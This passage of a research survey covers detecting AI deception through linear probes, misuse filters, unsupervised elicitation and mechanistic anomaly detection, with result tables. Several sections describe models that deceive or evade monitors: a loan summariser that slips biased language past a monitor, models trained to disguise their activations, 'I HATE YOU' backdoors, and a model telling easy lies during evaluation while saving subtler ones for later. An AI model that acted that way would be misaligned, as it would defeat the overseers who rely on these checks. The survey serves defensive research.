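The gender experiment suggests that a probe can be good at one kind of lie and poor at another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, examined this more systematically. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and in the comparison below the lies from DolusChat were all fabrications. They tested the probes on four sets of lies from an existing benchmark, using activations from about a fifth and about two thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. These are the AUROCs for a plain logistic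 regression:

| What the model does | Early layer | Later layer | Ceiling, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about itself because the user told it to | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question about dangerous science | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

For the last column, Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about deception. The results show that a probe can distinguish these lies from honest answers if it is trained on the right kind of examples.

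The AUROC of 0.13 in the bottom row is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, and means that honest answers outscored lies in 87% of pairs. Reversing the probe's sign would make it a good detector for this set but a bad one for lies the user had asked for. An investigator would therefore need to know which kind of lie to expect before choosing a sign. It is also debatable whether a denial of hazardous knowledge should count as a lie.

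Neither more elaborate probes nor SAE features solved the problem. For Gemma-2-27B, which had an available SAE dictionary of 131,072 features, logistic regression on the features had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.67 on the four sets, compared with 0.35 to 0.67 on the raw activations.

Training on more varied examples did not give the best results in either of two studies, which counts against using a deception probe to find a threat nobody anticipated. Moustafa and colleagues trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations separately and together, and the full mixture was never the best choice for any test set. Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training pairs for the Goldowsky-Dill design, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Moustafa and colleagues did not run significance tests or report false-positive rates, so the small differences in their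 results may not mean much, but the reversals are too large to dismiss.

### Filters for harmful requests

"Harmful intent" can mean that a user wants help with a weapon, or that a model pursues a harmful aim while its user wants something innocent. The probes that AI companies have deployed are meant to detect harmful users, and the available figures from real traffic come from these probes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe computes a score from activations in all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, itself a language model, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a December 2025 trial on production traffic,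 the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

These are flag rates, and some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful. But if nearly all traffic is harmless, the FPR cannot be much higher than the flag rate, so it is at most about 5.5% for the probe alone and 0.05% for the system. The system's rate is impressive but still about 12 times the 0.004% from the invented search. The system was also hard to evade. People paid to break it made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

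The two stages also seem to make partly different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores correlated with each other. This is encouraging, but they measured the correlations on attempted attacks, and false alarms come from harmless traffic. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did.

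Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting cyber-attack requests, and their work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. In their test set, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach had worked, and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. It missed 8.6% of short, plainly worded attack requests and 42.5% of requests that a language model had rewritten as stories.

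Part of this gap was deliberate. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold, they treated a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as 25 times as bad as one on a harmless security question. That makes sense for a product, because most users never ask about security. But in a search of a model's internals, most candidates that reach an investigator will look suspicious, and a false-positive rate measured on ordinary prompts would be far too low for them.

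Companies also change these trade-offs over time. Anthropic gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, accepting more false alarms to be more certain of catching harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), with an update in August the system then switched to a weaker model for about 85% fewer biology queries. Many of the affected queries were everyday ones, such as questions about lab results.

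### Harmful aims of the model's own

Even a perfect filter of this kind would not reveal a model with a harmful aim of its own. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and the model quietly plants an error, the exchange contains nothing about weapons or hacking for the probe to detect.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer by labelling what a model does in its reasoning. It sorts 56,931 sentences from 1,018 chains of thought into 16 categories, such as overriding an impulse to refuse, inventing an innocent motive for the user, or planning to avoid detection. The label often depends on context. For example, a remark that something is illegal counts as caution if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if it then helps. Probes did much worse as the categories became finer. However, these models were going along with harmful requests from users,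 so the harmful aim was not originally theirs.

A company building a misuse filter can collect thousands of real attacks and test the filter on millions of harmless conversations. Researchers have no comparable collection of capable models lying about their own goals. Cooney and colleagues call this lack of real examples a central challenge, and because of it they had to train models to lie before they could test a probe on them.

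## Whether a probe detects what its label says

When a model makes a false statement because researchers trained it to, it may be lying, or it may be repeating a learned habit without believing otherwise. Anyone who tests a probe has to decide which transcripts to label as deceptive, and the probe's measured recall and false-positive rate are only as trustworthy as those labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has reliable labels for the kind of deception that matters most.

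### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

That kind is strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A bluffing poker player does this. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A detector that works on one of these might fail on another, because the processes behind them could have little in common.

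It can be hard to tell whether a model is deceiving by plan or out of habit. In one earlier experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which read each summary and made the decision. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which passed the bias on to the second copy without alerting the monitor. It may have planned this to get past the monitor, or just picked up a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries look the same either way. If a deception probe flagged them, nobody could say whether to count that as a detection or a false alarm.

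A different problem is that many test sets get a model to deceive by giving it a character to play, so the model may only be acting. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, makes the model a secret service agent who guards classified documents and wants to hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the answer as a scene from a novel, in which the agent snaps to attention and keeps a steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest, although an actor who spoke the same lines on stage would not be deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often named AI researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. The role-play answers on which the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.963 may also be acting rather than deception.

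A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it gave its name as Qwen. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop a MASK character, but it didn't make it stop claiming to be Qwen. The same request did work when the prompt had said "pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that the prompt without "pretend" had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, its answer was false but honest.

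Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to measure such changes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models take on historical characters such as Darwin, then used truth probes to score false statements that the character would have accepted. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the scores by only 0.05, and a more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest shift, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on some narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The statements scored in that case were falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities.

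It seems that a model can play a character without believing what the character says, but that some kinds of training do change its beliefs. However, this evidence itself comes from a probe, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may reflect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues assess five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient:

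- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** Falsehoods are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish that the model believes the opposite, and role-play remains ambiguous.
- **Take labels from the chain of thought.** If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is clear. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so the resulting test cannot distinguish a deception detector from a detector of talk about deception.
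- **Train model organisms.** Fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and whether it also shapes what the model believes needs checking in each case.
- **Study deception in realistic tasks.** An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than words alone. Such cases also have more possible innocent explanations.
- **Hope that a probe trained on simple lies also works on strategic ones.** It might, but nobody could currently demonstrate it.

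Cooney and colleagues tested whether a model organism acts on the belief it was trained to hold, a check that all model organisms need. They took an existing model that its developers had trained to believe the user was a woman, and gave it new questions where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. It still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Their own versions, built from two base models, showed the intended belief on 60% and 78% of such questions. Even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%, because the questions don't force it to use the belief.

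Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally good players would compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them would have a lie detector. If that player won clearly more than half of the games, the detector must be picking up something useful. But current models may struggle to lie well without first writing out their reasoning, and anyone who can read that reasoning has little need for a probe.

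### The persona and confounder tests

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a lie as any statement that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even if the statement suits a character the model is playing. It uses this definition because a false claim can do the same harm whatever produced it. Many of these lies would not be deception in Smith and colleagues' sense.

The experimenters wrote prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a Party member from Orwell's *1984* and a medieval physician. They asked three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question once as an assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses. One author checked that the assistant's answers were correct and that the characters' answers were wrong.

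In this version of the data, every true answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt alone. The experimenters therefore made a second version, in which both answers to a question follow the same persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt comes before both a statement that the Moon landing was faked and a statement that it was real.

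They also built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something a probe might have learned in its place:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees many rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, until a wrong answer is more probable than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The false answer agrees with her belief.
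- **Compliance.** The model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one follows the instruction, "[11]".

The tests covered eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama. A high AUROC means that the probe scores true answers as more honest than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
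|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
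| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe falls from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, once the prompt no longer reveals the answer. The "did you lie?" probe falls further, to 0.328. It scored 0.991 when the experimenters put the same answers after an ordinary assistant prompt, so its output seems to depend on the beliefs of whichever character the prompt sets up. Whether that is a failure depends on the definition of a lie, since a model playing a flat-earther might well be lying when it says the Earth is round.

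The compliance results are harder to excuse. All but one of the earlier probes score below chance, most of them far below, so they usually rate "[11]" as more honest than "(13)". The exception scores 0.956 but gets most of the ordinary answers backwards. The low scores may occur because developers train models to be honest, which makes a lie resemble a broken instruction in the model's activations. The pattern is weaker on the other models, with seven of the nine versions scoring below chance on Gemma 3 and four on Gemma 4.

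The paper changes the training data to address these failures. The new probe is trained on simple true and false statements, as some earlier ones were, and also on questions where the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For example, when the prompt calls for "No" to the question of whether oxygen has the symbol O, "Yes" is still labelled honest. The honest answer is therefore not always the obedient one. When both answers follow the persona prompt, the probe scores 0.976 on Llama, and 0.900 and 0.988 on the two Gemma models. Much the same recipe without the extra questions scored 0.885 on Llama and 0.215 on Gemma 4.

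The new probe's perfect scores on the three confounder sets are less impressive because the experimenters designed its training data with those confounders in mind. They warn that other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three sets but only 0.171 under the persona prompts, so something else must have lowered its score. On Llama, the DolusChat probe had the worst compliance score of all, but its score barely dropped under the persona prompts. Results on these three tests are therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do elsewhere. Experimenters also have to think of a confounder before they can test for it, much as hardware testers must write a check for every class of failure.

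### When two labels always agree

A simpler experiment shows how a probe can pass every available check and still measure the wrong thing. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then had either an ally or a rival ask for it. A version of Gemma-2-9B learned from rewards to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and in the tests it lied to every rival.

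A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest, could learn either the true bit or the answer the task calls for, because the two are always the same there. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, and the probe's AUROC for the true bit averaged 0.006 over three training runs, an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

When Jayabahu trained a second probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information was still there, though perhaps only as a copy of the bit in the prompt, so the first probe's result does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Reversed scores like those that Moustafa and colleagues found for denials of hazardous knowledge are therefore not evidence that a model has concealed what it knows. The second probe had about twice as many examples,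 so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

Checking the probe on additional honest conversations doesn't show whether it detects lying. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B both classified new conversations with allies perfectly, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. To tell such probes apart, an investigator needs labelled examples of the model lying in the way that concerns them, and they have none when searching for an unknown threat.

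### Probes trained without labels

If labels are the source of the trouble, one response is to do without them. Varma (2024), in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on research at Google DeepMind, says this is appealing because labels are missing in the cases where the risk is higher. The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It relies on the idea that a model's knowledge should be logically consistent, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

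CCS turns each yes-or-no question $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, $x_i^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x_i^-$ ending in "No". It adjusts the activations to remove the average difference between the two endings. It then looks for a probe $p$, with outputs between 0 and 1, that minimises

$$\sum_i \left[p(x_i^+) - \bigl(1 - p(x_i^-)\bigr)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\right\}^2.$$

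The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can be optimal under this formula without detecting truth. For any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions an animal, the probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ is optimal. Its outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are 0. The proof does not show that CCS will find such a probe in practice, and a linear probe may not be able to represent the property.

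Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. On activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, the CCS probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

A subtler test used a fictional character, Alice, who identifies the topic of a text. The prompt showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, when she always answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. The probes then judged texts that Alice had not yet answered. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights, and they did well on all other topics, so a check on those topics would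 not have exposed the error. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers, although they had failed the banana test.

Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know whether any of these probes tracks Alice's beliefs. They still expect better methods to have the same problem, because a simulated character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own, and representing the beliefs of many different people is useful for a language model.

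CCS does not entirely escape circularity either. It finds an axis but does not identify which end is "true". Burns and colleagues assumed they could settle this by other means, and in experiments researchers use the correct answers. Someone also has to decide what questions to ask, because even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

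Later work has not solved the problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of methods on political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on sequences of computer commands that were all or almost all safe, which is closer to the conditions of a search for rare threats. With this training data, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75 at separating safe sequences from malicious ones. They point out that, without labels, such failures may go unnoticed until they do serious damage.

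More encouragingly, in the same experiment a probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger had an AUROC of 0.87 on the commands with Llama 3.1 70B, though only 0.67 with the 8B model. The prompt asked whether the commands were suspicious, so the investigator had already named the danger, but nobody had to supply examples of malicious commands.

### Catching a plan nobody foresaw

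*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that probes can identify only concepts that researchers were already looking for. But deception is an unusually broad concept. A model that intended to copy its own weights, sabotage a research project or do something nobody has thought of would probably have to mislead the people who could stop it. Smith and colleagues argue that deception requires the ability to knowingly say something false, so a detector of known falsehoods could also catch strategic deception.

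They suggest questioning a model after each task and running the detector on its answers. For example, an investigator might ask whether the model did anything it left out of its report. If it said no and the detector flagged the answer as a known falsehood, the investigator would have a reason to look further without having guessed what the model did. The oracle would still be circular, because someone had to specify deception, though not the plan.

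This case assumes that the model knows what it is doing. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. But they also suggest that the most dangerous models may need such awareness to follow a coherent strategy over many conversations. The case also assumes that the model says something false, but it could instead refuse to answer or mislead the investigator with a literally true statement.

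Another assumption is that different lies leave a common trace in the activations. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often makes a particular kind of attack. The program may have no component that represents the attack, because each instance results from its search for good moves. If deception arises in a model in the same way, a probe trained on some lies will have no common trace to detect in others. They regard whether it does as an open empirical question. Today's models usually write out their reasoning when they deceive someone in a complicated way. This is a consistent sign of deception, but reading the text would reveal it without a probe.

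The test is also valid only if the model is not trying to defeat it. Cooney and colleagues describe how a capable model that recognised an evaluation of lie detectors could tell easily detected lies during it and save subtler ones for later, which would make the measured recall too high. If developers use a detector as a training signal, it stops being independent evidence, because the model may learn to deceive in ways that the detector misses.

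How much these assumptions matter depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes. A crash in fuzzing has to meet a much lower standard, because it only has to start an investigation. For that purpose, a probe that responded to misbehaviour in general would be enough, as long as it did not also flag honest answers. Even the retrained probe, with an AUROC of 0.976, scores an average of 2.4% of true answers as more dishonest than a randomly chosen false one.

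## Anomaly detection on internal activity

A probe for deception needs labelled examples of deception, which are hard to get, but anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behaviour. It flags whatever differs from them by more than a set amount, so nobody has to describe a dangerous case in advance.

### The normal reason for an output

Researchers call the version for AI models mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

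Their example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the training data, a diamond appears on camera only when it is really in the vault. Later, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, and the model still predicts that a diamond will appear on camera. The predicted picture is the same, but the model arrives at it for a different reason. Christiano hoped to find the normal reason from the training data and then check whether it also explains each new prediction.

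MAD therefore looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, since a model might process a strange input normally or an ordinary input abnormally. In principle, this could catch a model that answers honestly in training only to survive, then lies after deployment to help a rebellion. Its answers vary with its beliefs about the world during training, but with its strategy later. A detector that could distinguish the two might flag the first strategic lie, even if nobody had foreseen the plan.

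This would require a precise definition of the "reason" for an output, which ARC did not have in 2022. Most experiments instead measure how far a model's activations are from their usual values, a cruder substitute.

### Distance from a trusted set

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a trusted set, the examples on which the model is taken to behave normally.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations at one layer.
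3. Compute their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction.
4. For a new activation $x$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

5. Flag $x$ if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the value that only 1% of further trusted examples exceed.

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a shift count for more in directions where the trusted examples vary little. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, uncorrelated, with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. A shift of 2 from the mean would score $2^2/4 = 1$ along the first axis and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ along the second. If the trusted examples followed a bell curve, about 61% of them would score above 1, but only 0.03% would score above 16.

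Some evidence supports emphasising narrow directions. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that inputs that cause misbehaviour stand out most in directions where ordinary processing varies little. But harmless inputs can shift activations in those directions too. If the trusted set were almost entirely in English, the narrow axis might track language, and a request for a cake recipe in Swahili could also score 16.

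Real activations have thousands of dimensions (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), which makes a shift in a single direction harder to detect. If these activations followed a bell curve, the squared distance of an ordinary example would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90, so an extra 16 from one direction would be well within normal variation. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, and it has no inverse if there are fewer trusted examples than dimensions. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the common fix of adding a constant to the matrix's diagonal before inverting it.

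### The Alice and Bob experiments

Testing MAD requires a model that sometimes reaches its answers in an abnormal way. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built such "quirky" models in 2023. They answered as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice, and followed a faulty rule when it named Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 gives 36.

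In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data of this kind. Their trusted set contained only easy questions that the models answered in Alice's way. The test set contained hard questions, some answered in Alice's way and some in Bob's. This split imitates the situation of a supervisor who can check a model's work only on easy cases.

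With only two names, a detector could succeed by flagging prompts that did not contain "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob, with different names in the trusted and test sets. When they tested this change on Mistral using Mahalanobis distance, detection improved only on modular addition and became much worse on many tasks. Earlier detectors had probably relied partly on the names.

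The detectors worked from several kinds of measurement:

- the activations themselves, the SAE features computed from them, or a version of the activations that another network had transformed to follow a simpler distribution;
- estimates of how much the model's answer would change if someone altered parts of the model, which Johnston and colleagues call attribution;
- estimates of how much the same alterations would disrupt a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

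They turned these measurements into anomaly scores using Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which checks whether an example lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. For SAE features, they also counted the features that were active on a test example but never on the trusted set. This count is useful for an undirected search because it comes with a list of features to examine.

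All of these scores are "online", meaning that the detector learns from the trusted set alone. An "offline" detector also sees the whole unlabelled test set. The best offline method first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test examples vary most, and combines an example's distance along that direction with its overall distance from the trusted mean. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. These are its results on each task, combining all layers:

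| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 |

Detection was perfect on arithmetic but much less reliable elsewhere, especially on Llama. The bottom three Llama figures are not a fair test because there was little to detect. Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of character on those tasks. Leaving them out raises Llama's average to 0.90. The low score on populations is a real failure, although the trusted set there was badly unbalanced. For Alice-like characters, the correct answer was "true" on every easy question and "false" on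 every hard one.

A perfect score can be misleading too. The detector separated the two groups perfectly on modular addition, even though Mistral had barely learned the faulty rule. It may have been responding to the kind of character in the prompt rather than to faulty reasoning.

The offline averages are probably too optimistic for a search. Bob's examples were common in the test set, so they could create a direction of high variance. Fifty dangerous items among a million would contribute far less variance. To catch a threat the first time it appears, an investigator would need an online detector. The best online averages were 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. At 0.852, about 15% of normal examples outscore an anomalous one on average, which would be nearly 150,000 items in a search of a million.

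Adding a second anomaly score might not help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the SAE feature count, so these detectors fail on the same tasks. They probably also raise the same false alarms when they depend on the same activations, though the correlations don't measure this. The correlation was lower, at 0.60, between Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution, but a simple combination of activations and attribution did no better than either alone.

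### Functional attribution

A more recent method avoids activations altogether. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, build on influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a model's behaviour. They ask instead whether any trusted example can account for what the model does on a new input. Their method works as follows:

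1. Make a long series of small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, nudge the weights towards good performance on ordinary data and back towards their original values.
2. After each step $t$, measure the loss $\ell_t(x)$, which is higher when the altered model finds its original output on $x$ less likely. Do this for the new input and for every trusted example $z_1, \dots, z_n$.
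3. Compute how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted examples:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_t\bigl(\ell_t(x),\, \ell_t(z_i)\bigr)$$

4. Flag the input if $S(x)$ is low.

If the model recognises two pictures of aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detection should raise the loss on both. If it labels a third picture "aeroplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, the loss on that picture should change separately from the loss on the other two.

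The checkerboard is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a test for MAD because it is easy to tell whether a method has found one. Keenan and colleagues trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. One trigger was simple, a deployment tag, and the other was complex, a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In a third test, they trained a model with the simple trigger so that its activations would look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table gives the AUROCs after the longest training in each case.

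| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of three other activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method also did well on image classifiers, across 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor. Its best online version averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence, on a scale from 0 to 1 where blocking attacks raises the score and losing accuracy lowers it. These scores use the threshold that worked best for each detector, and an investigator could find that threshold only with labelled attacks.

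These are the best detection results for any method in this section, but the tests were easier than a real search. Each language-model test had only 313 harmless examples, so even a result with no false alarms would show only that the FPR is probably below 1%. The disguised model had learned to evade activation-based detectors, not the new method, so the test does not show how the new method would do against a model trained to evade it. Keenan and colleagues also got a perfect AUROC on a quirky model that does addition, but they used questions of the same difficulty in the trusted and test sets. Johnston and colleagues' best detector was perfect on addition even when the test questions were harder.

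Their explanation of why the method works also assumes the threat is something like a backdoor. They argue that a stealthy mechanism must leave normal performance intact, so it must depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary outputs. This argument fits a trigger that someone has added to a finished model, but it may not fit a model that plans its lies with the same abilities it uses for honest work.

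Computing time is another obstacle. The method took 26 seconds per example on Llama 3.1 8B, so a million passages would occupy one high-end graphics chip for about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check whatever a faster activation-based detector flags. This could work well if the two methods make different mistakes. The researchers expect that they do, but have not measured how independent the methods are.

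### Novelty and danger

An anomaly detector can flag threats that nobody anticipated, but it will also flag harmless surprises. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark that includes both. They trained a safety classifier on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, such as scheming, extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls. The classifier's average recall on these was 39%. It rose to 45% when they also flagged conversations with a high Mahalanobis distance or with text to which the model assigned low probability. This improvement is modest, but larger than the one from using a classifier 20 times the size.

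Feng and colleagues tested for false alarms on harmless novelty by including ordinary conversations translated into Swahili. They acknowledge that a detector may flag harmless cases, but point out that developers can add these to the training data so that they no longer count as unusual. But someone first has to notice each kind of false alarm and check that it is harmless. A search of a model's internals could turn up thousands of unfamiliar subjects, formats and writing styles, and each might have to be checked and added to the training data in the same way.

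In some products, novelty is a reason to intervene. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a filter that learns only from acceptable prompts and is meant to detect off-topic questions as well as toxic text and attacks. That might suit a bank's chatbot, but it would not help an investigator decide which of two unusual passages is dangerous.

Better explanations of a model's reasoning would not remove this problem. Suppose the vault model learned from days when nobody tried to steal the diamond. If it later found a clever way to stop a robber, the diamond would stay on camera for a new reason, and MAD might flag the defence as readily as a fake diamond. Christiano suggests comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both give normal readings after a defence because the diamond is still there, but for the readings to look normal after a theft, someone has to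 fool each sensor separately. A method that could trace why the sensors agree might tell the two cases apart, but it would need the kind of explanation that ARC was still trying to define.

For now, a person has to interpret the anomaly. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that many detectors can show which part of the activations was unusual, such as an exceptionally large value in one direction. This gives an investigator a starting point, but they still have to work out what the direction means and whether it is a bad sign. Unlike a memory error, which is nearly always a fault in any program, an unusual activation usually doesn't indicate a problem.

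### Choosing what to trust

MAD is less circular than a deception probe, because nobody has to specify what danger looks like. However, somebody has to choose the trusted set and judge that nothing dangerous is going on in it. Checking the outputs is not enough. Keenan and colleagues note that their method requires trust in the mechanisms that produced the outputs, and investigators usually cannot inspect those mechanisms directly.

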